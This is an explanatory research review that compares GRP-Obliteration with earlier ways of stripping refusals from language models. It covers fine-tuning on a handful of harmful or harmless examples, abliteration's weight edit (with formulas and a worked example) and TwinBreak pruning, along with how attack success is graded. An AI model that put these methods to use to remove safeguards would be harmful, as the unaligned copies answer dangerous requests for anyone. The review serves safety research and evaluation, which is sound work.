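# GRP-Obliteration compared with earlier fine-tuning attacks on the safety training of language models

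## Safety training and how changes to the weights remove it

GRP-Obliteration is a method for removing safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026) that reinforcement learning on one prompt, with no example answer, removes most refusals from fifteen language models that anyone can download. Other researchers had removed safety training many times before. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, lists five earlier demonstrations, one of which needed roughly a hundred examples and another less than $200 of computing.

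### What safety training adds

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers struggle to remove knowledge afterwards. Pretraining alone does not make a model consistently refuse harmful requests. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. The developer either trains the model to imitate refusals of harmful requests, or has it generate its own answers and rewards the acceptable ones.

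Both techniques change how the model responds to a request but usually leave its underlying capabilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes safety training as often a behavioural "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. One reason to accept this description is that the withheld answers are easy to bring back. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, recounts a 2023 experiment in which ten harmful examples overrode many of the guardrails of two models. The models then complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware code. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model to program, so the models must already have had that ability.

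Restoring refusals takes just as little training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models from two families on harmless data, which made them refuse harmful requests less often. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and 50 examples were enough after 5,000 samples. Forcing the answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also brought back many of the refusals, without retraining. A fixed phrase carries no information about which requests are harmful, so the models must have retained that information even when they failed to refuse.

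Removing a model's refusals exposes much less knowledge of a subject if the developer filtered that subject out of the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a model whose developers had removed text on biological hazards. That model resisted learning the material through fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with protections added after pretraining. Most models have not been filtered this thoroughly, so removing their refusals exposes the knowledge.

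### Jailbreaks and unalignment

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards without changing its weights (the numerical parameters that the model has learned). The attacker has to disguise each harmful request with a role-play or some other framing, because the model still refuses the same request in plain words. Jailbreaks are plentiful. The Singapore document reports that one competition produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems. But the developer of a closed model can study jailbreaks and train the model to resist them.

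Unalignment changes the model's weights, so the attacker does it only once. The altered copy then answers harmful questions from anyone who uses it, without a special prompt.

Jailbreak prompts and changes to the weights also differ in the quality of the answers they produce. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that rewriting requests the way jailbreaks do makes a model's answers markedly worse, because the changes that get past the refusal also interfere with the task. An unaligned model can be given the question as the user wrote it, which avoids this problem, though the change to its weights may have damaged it in other ways.

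Safety training is still useful. When Microsoft announced the February result, it wrote that alignment meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. Safety training becomes vulnerable when someone trains or edits the model further.

### Who can alter the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone who downloads them can run, retrain or edit the model and pass on the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples and stresses that such a release is irreversible, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Users who run the model themselves can switch off any filters that screen its inputs and outputs, so the model's own refusals are the main barrier.

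People routinely remove that barrier. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested several edited models in a pilot study in July 2026 and found almost no guardrails left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to edit a model themselves, but this matters less once someone else has posted an edited copy. The models are also capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

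Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can also change a model's weights, though they never have direct access to them. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains the model and serves the customized version. Some services have included reinforcement learning. Under OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that gives each response a numerical score. What a customer can do depends on the provider's limits. Microsoft documents two for its Azure service: an automatic screen that fails the training job if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and a test of the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

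Such limits have sometimes failed. One of the five demonstrations in the *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* paper removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service. A provider can still withdraw a model it hosts, and OpenAI, the largest name in this market, is leaving it. OpenAI notified developers of changes to self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and has since closed the platform to new users, according to its *Fine-tuning best practices*. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Most research on unalignment, including Microsoft's, concerns open-weight models.

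### How researchers measure removal

To find out whether a model has lost its safety training, researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to it and grade the answers. JailbreakBench, one such benchmark, has 100 requests, and AdvBench has 520. The usual result is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = answers that the grader counts as successful ÷ harmful requests tested

The name comes from research on jailbreaks. For an unaligned model, the "attack" was the earlier change to its weights, and the test requests contain no jailbreak.

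Everything then depends on the grader. Early studies searched the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted a success wherever they found none. Souly and colleagues compared this and other graders with human raters on 1,361 answers, each scored from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. Phrase-matching overstated the human score by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale. Many answers contained no refusal and no usable information either. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, therefore scores an answer as

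score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. An empty answer gets nothing, just as a refusal does. This grader overstated the human score by only 0.01.

Most graders are now judges, models that read the request and the answer and return a verdict. (In reinforcement learning, a judge can also separately supply the reward during training.) Judges disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated graders on the same human-labelled answers. Among 330 answers with no outright refusals, more than a third of those that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The best of the six, JADES, wrongly counted only 3.9% of the failed answers as successes. Mu ran the five prompt-based judges on the same underlying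 model, so the figures compare grading procedures and may not match each tool as released. Even so, they are reason to check which grader each paper used before comparing ASRs across papers.

ASR also doesn't measure whether the model still works. Researchers measure this, which they call utility, with ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and instruction-following. They often report utility relative to the unaltered model, so that 1.0 means no loss. Russinovich and colleagues report a case that shows why both numbers are necessary. It involves Ministral 3 14B Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral, and a publicly released copy that had undergone abliteration, a direct edit to the weights meant to disable refusal.

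| Benchmark | What it tests | Unaltered model | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | 67.7 | 24.5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 84.8 | 1.7 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests, graded by the safety classifier LlamaGuard | 1.9 | 89.6 |
| Sorry-Bench | Harmful requests, graded by a judge trained for this benchmark | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, graded by StrongREJECT's fine-tuned scorer | 6.4 | 0.8 |

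The edit appeared highly successful on AdvBench, but the copy could hardly solve school math problems, and its MMLU score of 24.5 is about what random guessing would earn on four-option questions. On the two graders designed to measure real compliance, it scored lower than the original model, which at least answered some of the requests. Most likely, the copy produced useless text that LlamaGuard still flagged as unsafe. Mu warns that moderation classifiers generally have this weakness because they estimate whether a text is harmful rather than whether it fulfils the request.

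The problem was with that copy, not with abliteration in general. An abliterated copy of another model in the same study, Qwen3-8B, kept nearly all of its MMLU score and reached 74.9 on StrongREJECT.

The Microsoft team calls a rise in ASR that comes mainly from damage to the model "unalignment by degradation", and penalizes it by multiplying ASR by relative utility. The broken Ministral copy's ASR, averaged over the five safety benchmarks, is still 53%. Its average relative utility over six ordinary benchmarks is about 0.39, so the product is about 0.21. Even 0.39 overstates the model's remaining ability, since a model that guesses at random on multiple-choice tests keeps a good part of its old score.

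Benchmarks sample only a few abilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a broader measure of how much a model has changed. It compares the probabilities that the altered model and the original assign to each possible next token, taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two and averaging it over the text that the altered model tends to write. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the altered model often writes things that the original would almost never have written. It measures the size of a change but not whether the change is for better or worse, so a switch from refusing to complying raises it just as a loss of grammar would. Unalignment methods use it mainly during training, as a penalty that keeps the model close to the original while they remove its refusals.

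### Three families of method

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on a small set of requests paired with answers to imitate. Abliteration needs no further training. It finds a "refusal direction" in the model's internal activations, which separates harmful from harmless requests and helps cause refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction. GRP-Obliteration (GRP-Oblit) uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model on requests without answers. A judge scores the answers the model produces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

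## Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples

Developers use supervised fine-tuning in safety training to teach a model to imitate refusals. Anyone who can train the model further can use the same method with answers that comply with harmful requests. In October 2023 two research groups reported that fine-tuning on 100 such examples, and in one case ten, removed most of a model's refusals. Later studies got similar results with training data that contained nothing harmful.

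### The loss and what it requires

A training example pairs a request x with an answer y. A model with weights θ assigns some probability to every possible answer, and SFT adjusts θ to make the supplied answer more probable. It does so by minimizing a loss, the negative log-probability of the supplied answers added up over the training set:

loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the term for each example is itself a sum over the tokens of the answer:

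−log p_θ(y | x) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token's term in the loss depends on how probable the model found that token, given the request and the part of the supplied answer before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. If p is the probability of the supplied token, the gradient on the model's raw score for that token has size 1 − p. Training therefore changes the model very little where it already gave the supplied token a high probability, and much more where the token was improbable.

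The formula has no term for safety, so the same loss trains a model to refuse when y is a refusal and to comply when y is a harmful answer.

However, the SFT formula requires y, so someone must supply an answer to each harmful request. People can write the answers, take them from an existing collection or generate them with another model that does not refuse. GRP-Oblit does not need these supplied answers.

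### The 2023 experiments

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the attack took about one hour on a single GPU. Language models generated the questions and answers, and the researchers checked the final 100 pairs by hand. They then tested the chat models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that the training data did not cover.

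The models violated their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of the test questions before fine-tuning and on 98% to 99.5% afterwards. Meta had trained the two Llama 2 models in the study on about 100,000 safety examples, a thousand times as many as the attack needed to undo that training.

The change also spread beyond the training data, which consisted of single questions in English. The altered Llama 2 13B violated its rules on 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. In 28 of 30 conversations, the altered models still gave unsafe answers in the second turn.

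The models kept nearly all their ordinary abilities. Across six benchmarks, no model's average score fell by more than one point, and some rose. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more, and one Baichuan 2 model lost six points on a common-sense test. Russinovich and colleagues write that unalignment by fine-tuning often requires extensive data curation and degrades utility. These results show little degradation, although the models are old and the benchmarks only partly overlap with Microsoft's.

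Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used still less data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights they could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's service. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

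| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A general instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
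| A second general instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| A dataset of instructions about images | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on them took five weight updates. Ten examples were nearly as effective as 100 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Llama 2 gave fully harmful answers to only half of the instructions after ten examples and needed 50 to reach its maximum rate of about 80%.

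The identity-shifting examples contained no harmful requests or answers. They trained the model to adopt a persona devoted to obedience and to carry out harmless instructions in that role. Part of the effect may have come from the test prompts, which included the persona's system prompt and addressed the model by its new name. The fine-tuning clearly mattered, because the models scored 0% under the same system prompt before fine-tuning, but a model that needs such a prompt to comply with harmful requests is not fully unaligned.

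Two years later, Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, found that this result was fragile. When they trained Llama 2 on the same ten examples in a different order, the ASR fell from 78% to as low as 8%. Reordering the examples does not change what they mean, so Xie and colleagues doubt that the model had simply learned an obedient identity. With the examples shuffled, the ASR averaged 32% across ten models and was only 11% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-4.1, two of the strongest.

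Openly harmful examples have remained effective on newer models. Xie and colleagues repeated that attack on the same ten models as a baseline, and it reached an average ASR of 97%, with no model below 95%. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, compared one SFT method with the weight edit behind abliteration on six models, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. SFT cut refusal rates by 62.3% on conventional chat models and by 45.3% on reasoning models, while the weight edit cut them by 74.4% and 29.3%. Each method did better on three of the six models. The reasoning models refused less often to begin with, so both methods had fewer refusals to remove.

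Researchers have also got training sets past the filters on hosted services, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that removing GPT-4.1's refusals took less than an hour.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

The last three rows of the table come from ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained both models on popular datasets of everyday instructions, as a business customizing a chatbot might, and both became more willing to answer harmful requests. The damage was much smaller than with harmful examples, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work directly against its tendency to refuse.

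Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the worst ones by estimating how training on a harmless example z would affect the loss on a harmful example z′. If one step of training on z, with step size η, changes the weights from θ to θ′, then to a first approximation

loss(z′; θ) − loss(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇loss(z; θ), ∇loss(z′; θ)⟩

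The right-hand side is the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. When the gradients point in similar directions, a step that teaches the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more probable. He and colleagues ranked the examples in two general instruction datasets, placing highest those whose gradients were most similar to those of harmful answers and least similar to those of safe answers to the same requests. Their second method compared the model's internal activations instead of its gradients.

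They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had complied with none of the test requests, on 100 examples at a time. Random examples from the first dataset raised the ASR to 13%. The 100 examples selected by the activation method raised it to 71%, compared with 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples. On the second dataset, random examples gave 8.2% and the gradient method's selection gave 53.3%, though results on this dataset varied widely between runs. In both datasets, the best selection of 100 raised the ASR more than the whole dataset did. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems.

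These figures come from a judge that counted only explicit, useful help with the request. Phrase-matching would have given nearly 95% instead of the 71%, the same kind of exaggeration Souly and colleagues measured.

The ranking can also help people avoid the damage. The 100 examples ranked lowest by gradient in the first dataset raised the ASR to only 3.8%, well below the random selection. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) looked for outliers in a harmless dataset and also found that small selections could seriously weaken a model's safety training.

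Harmless training sets that remove refusals can be as small as the smallest harmful ones. Xie and colleagues used ten harmless questions, and the average ASR over their ten models was 94.8%, compared with 97% for harmful data. They explain this as a kind of forgetting. On their account, the model already knows how to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless data can break the learned link between such questions and refusal.

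Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, give a more precise account by comparing how the model would have responded to each request before training with the answer supplied in the example. A harmful example trains the model to comply where it would have refused. A harmless example can do the same if the request sounds dangerous enough that the model would have refused it, and the supplied answer is helpful. The model may then learn to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful.

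This happens only if the model refuses the training requests often enough before training and has no shortcut, meaning a superficial rule that lets it fit the supplied answers without changing how it treats other requests. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding alarming words to harmless requests and keeping the harmless answers. Two of the training sets used the same words, and the model initially refused 94% of requests in the first and 91% in the second. In the first set, the words always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore them there. After training, its ASR on AdvBench was 5%. The second set had no such shortcut, and the ASR was 69%.

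Removing the shortcut was not enough by itself. When the model had refused only a third of the requests before training, the attack success rate (ASR) after training was 11%, even though no simple rule was available. Across all nine versions of the experiment, the initial refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the final ASR.

Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which tends to exaggerate ASR. But that weakness affects both training sets and is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference between them.

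The two conditions also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning does limited damage. The model would have answered most everyday requests anyway, so training on them involves little or no change from refusing to complying.

### Why so few examples are enough

Fine-tuning a model on ten examples can undo much of its safety training, which can take 100,000 examples. The best-known explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and support the explanation with several experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma models.

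Refusals usually begin in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Qi's team then forced the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. After pretraining, the models already rarely gave instructions once an answer had begun with a refusal, so safety training only has to make the opening words likely.

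Researchers compared models before and after safety training by measuring the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

A simple calculation illustrates the weakness. Suppose that a harmful answer h consists of a first token h₁ and a remainder. Then

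p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(remainder | x, h₁)

Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. The model then never produces h on its own, but if anything causes it to write h₁, it is certain to write the rest.

Ordinary safety training does not correct this. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

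Safety training makes the opening tokens of a harmful answer improbable, so when a model is fine-tuned on such answers, these tokens have the highest loss and the largest gradients. The later tokens are already fairly probable given that opening, so the model has little left to learn about them. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the model's predictions at the same few positions on which the refusal depends. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, to 76.4% after four and to 87.9% after six.

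To test whether this change causes the model to stop refusing, the team modified the training loss to strongly resist any shift in the first five tokens and leave the later ones almost free. Training on the same harmful examples then gave an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. For identity-shifting data, the figures were 8.1% and 79.5%. The model could still learn ordinary tasks, such as summarizing conversations, almost as well as before. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning weakens safety training mainly by changing the opening tokens. The modified loss protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses to use that loss, so a hosted service could adopt it, but the developer of an open-weight model could not impose it on others.

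Shallow safety training is only part of the explanation, because deeper training makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Qi et al. (2024) trained Llama 2 on artificial answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the resulting model completed the answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less. Fine-tuning on harmful data still removed its refusals, although the ASR was lower in several cases. SFT can change later tokens as well as early ones when the loss on them is high.

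More recent work suggests that shallowness comes from how developers train models and is not an inherent limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented safety examples in stages instead of all together and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression across three models was 2.7 times that of standard training. The models were also more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. These attacks are a different test from retraining, in which the attacker can change the weights at every depth.

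Models' internal activations also still indicate that a text is harmful after the models have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these activations at different points in a harmful answer. The signal was weak at the words of the answer, but strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. It became clearer as the answer went on. The link between recognizing harm and refusing is therefore shallow. A few examples might be enough to break that link, whereas erasing the recognition would take much more training.

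The shallow-alignment account explains why fine-tuning removes refusals quickly, because most of the necessary change is concentrated in a few tokens. Wang's account concerns how far the change spreads to requests outside the training set. For an attack with very few examples to work, each example must have a large effect, and the model must have no easy way to treat the examples as exceptions.

### The smallest supervised sets

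The smallest supervised sets reported to remove safety training contain ten examples. Qi et al. (2023) used ten harmful examples or ten identity-shifting ones, and Xie et al. used ten harmless questions. Yang et al. fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on as few as 50 examples, after which it violated its rules on 93% of the test questions, compared with 99.5% after 100 examples.

No published experiment appears to have removed a model's safety training by SFT on one example. Two results come close from different sides.

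In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, presented at a workshop in July 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan used a single training example to find a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. They found the vector by gradient descent, much as SFT finds new weights. A vector learned from one example changed the model's behaviour on many other inputs, and the accompanying blog post lists refusal among the behaviours it affected. One example can therefore carry enough information to change refusal broadly. However, this is not unalignment by the definition used here, because the model's weights don't change and the effect lasts only while someone adds the vector.

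The other result does change the weights, but it restores refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that had lost their safety training through harmful fine-tuning and trained them further on one safe example. This restored the original level of safety in five models, regardless of their size or the number of harmful examples used in the earlier fine-tuning. They attribute this to the "low-rank" structure of the safety gradient, which means that different safety examples push the weights in much the same few directions, so one example can replace many.

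One harmful example may not remove refusals as well as one safety example restores them, even if the gradients of harmful examples have a similar structure. Restoring refusals could be easier because the fine-tuned models had already learned to refuse and may have kept most of what they needed. Wang's second condition also suggests a difficulty, because a model trained on a single request with a fixed answer can memorize that answer and go on refusing everything else. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

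Microsoft's result goes beyond the published work on SFT because it needs one prompt instead of ten examples, and no supplied answer. However, the number of prompts and the number of examples are not directly comparable. An SFT example contains one answer, which the model sees again on every pass through the data. In GRP-Oblit-1, the model writes many different answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The prompt is the only text that a person has to supply, but the model learns from all of these answers, and much of the information about what counts as a good answer comes from the judge.

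The Microsoft paper also does not show that GRP-Oblit removes refusals more effectively than SFT. Russinovich and colleagues discuss SFT as earlier work, but they compared GRP-Oblit only with abliteration and TwinBreak, which deletes parameters linked to safety. Their claim to outperform existing techniques is based on those two comparisons.

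## Deleting the refusal direction from the weights

Abliteration edits the weights directly, without the example answers or further training that supervised fine-tuning requires. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and tested it on 13 chat models.

### How the edit works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into predictions for the next token. The list at any stage is an activation, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

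Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations just after the end of the request, before the model had written anything. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the candidate refusal direction is their difference:

r = μ − ν

They computed this at every layer and at several positions, then kept the vector r that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little other change to the model's behaviour. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

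For any activation x, the number r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along the refusal direction. Subtracting that part removes it and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged:

x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x

This calculation affects the model only while someone applies it. To make the change permanent, the researchers applied it to the weights instead. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

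W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The residual stream is the sum of these matrices' outputs and some constant terms, which need the same edit. If no term has a component along r̂, the sum has none either, so editing the weights has exactly the same effect as deleting the direction at every step.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the stream held only two numbers per token, with averages μ = (4, 5) for harmful requests and ν = (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction and the harmless average only 1.4. Removing those parts gives

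μ′ = (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

ν′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The two averages now coincide. This would happen with any starting numbers, because the averages differed only by r and the projection removes r.

If W is the identity matrix, which copies its input to the stream, the edited matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Given the input (4, 5), it writes (0.16, −0.12), the same result as before. Its output has no component along r̂, whatever the input.

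The example also shows two limits of the edit. The harmless average loses its component of 1.4 along r̂, so the edit also changes how the model processes harmless requests. Individual requests can also remain distinguishable even though the two averages now coincide. A harmful request at (5, 4) moves to (1.28, −0.96), well away from the harmless average, and a later layer could still use that difference to detect the harmful request.

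### Tests on 13 chat models

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To test whether the direction controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues tried both deleting it and adding it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction sharply reduced the refusals, and a safety classifier flagged many of the new answers as unsafe. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

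The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone. Deleting the direction shows that refusal depends on it, and adding the direction shows that it is enough to cause a refusal when nothing else would.

The team also found that a jailbreak acted on the same direction. Appending a string of seemingly meaningless text to a harmful request made the smallest Qwen model comply. The string reduced the activations' component along r̂ to about its level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The team studied only one string and one model.

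On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, success depended heavily on the model family and on the system prompt:

| Model | ASR with the default system prompt | ASR without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the gap. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can omit the system prompt, so the right-hand column better shows what the edit achieves.

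The side effects were small. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of science questions) changed by no more than 1.5 points. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a cautious answer resembles a refusal. Abliteration can do more damage, as it did to the Ministral model whose MMLU score fell to chance level.

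Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof. They showed that each model has such a direction, but not that their method was the best way to find it. They also left open what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence, and the name "refusal direction" describes only the effect of changing it.

### Why the method needs no harmful answers

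Abliteration doesn't need the supplied answers that supervised fine-tuning learns from, because it uses information already in the model. Safety training has made the model process harmful requests differently from harmless ones, and this difference appears before the first word of the answer. Researchers therefore only have to run the model on the requests, average the activations and multiply some matrices, without minimizing a loss. The edited model then answers from what it learned in pretraining.

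The harmless requests are necessary because the average activation on harmful ones mostly reflects features that all the requests share, such as being questions in English and following the model's chat format. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests cancels these shared features.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. The edit requires reading activations and changing individual matrices, so it works on open-weight models but not through a hosted service that accepts only training data.

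### TwinBreak and closely matched prompts

The harmful and harmless requests in these experiments may also differ in subject, such as weapons and cooking, so the difference between the averages partly reflects subject. Two groups tried to remove this effect by matching the prompts more closely, and they got opposite results.

*TwinBreak* (Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2025) compares safety training to a backdoor, a hidden function that makes a neural network give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. Defenders look for the parameters that respond to the trigger and delete them (pruning). TwinBreak prunes the parameters involved in refusal in the same way. To find them, it pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless "twin" of nearly the same wording and content, then marks the parameters involved where the twins' activations differ most as related to safety.

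Some of those parameters also matter for ordinary language. To find them, TwinBreak compares pairs of harmless prompts, whose activations differ for reasons unrelated to safety, and spares the parameters that stand out in this comparison. It then prunes the remaining candidates in several rounds. Abliteration removes one direction from the output of many matrices, whereas TwinBreak deletes selected parameters and leaves the others unchanged.

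Krauß and colleagues reported success rates of 89% to 98% on 16 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with little loss of utility. They also found that the pruned model often needs to write only the beginning of an answer. The original model can then take over and usually continues without refusing, as the shallow-alignment account would predict.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, applied a similar idea to abliteration and found that it did not work. The study used a Qwen 3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. Petrov contrasted each category either with harmless prompts on the same subject, such as defensive cybersecurity for the hacking prompts, or with a general mixture of harmless prompts. Removing the directions found with the general mixture, at any one of six layers,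 ended all refusals on ten test prompts. With the matched prompts, the model still refused at least nine of the ten at every layer and strength that Petrov reported.

Petrov attributes the failure to matching the subjects, which cancels most of the difference between the two sets of activations and left an r about a tenth as large, too small for its removal to affect the model. However, the projection formula uses r̂, which has length 1 regardless of the length of r. A short r would weaken the edit only if the software scaled the edit by the length of r, or if random variation made up so much of r that it pointed the wrong way.

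TwinBreak's success suggests that closely matched prompts carry information about refusal, although TwinBreak uses that information to choose parameters rather than to compute a direction. Petrov's result comes from one small model of an unusual design, with ten test prompts per setting. It suggests that a cleaner comparison does not automatically give a better edit, but it doesn't establish that matched prompts fail in general.

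### One direction, several or a cone

Researchers have disputed the single-direction account since 2025. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that cause refusals when added, stop them when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The directions they found damaged TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than the difference between averages did. Their search is more complicated than abliteration because it needs gradients and target answers.

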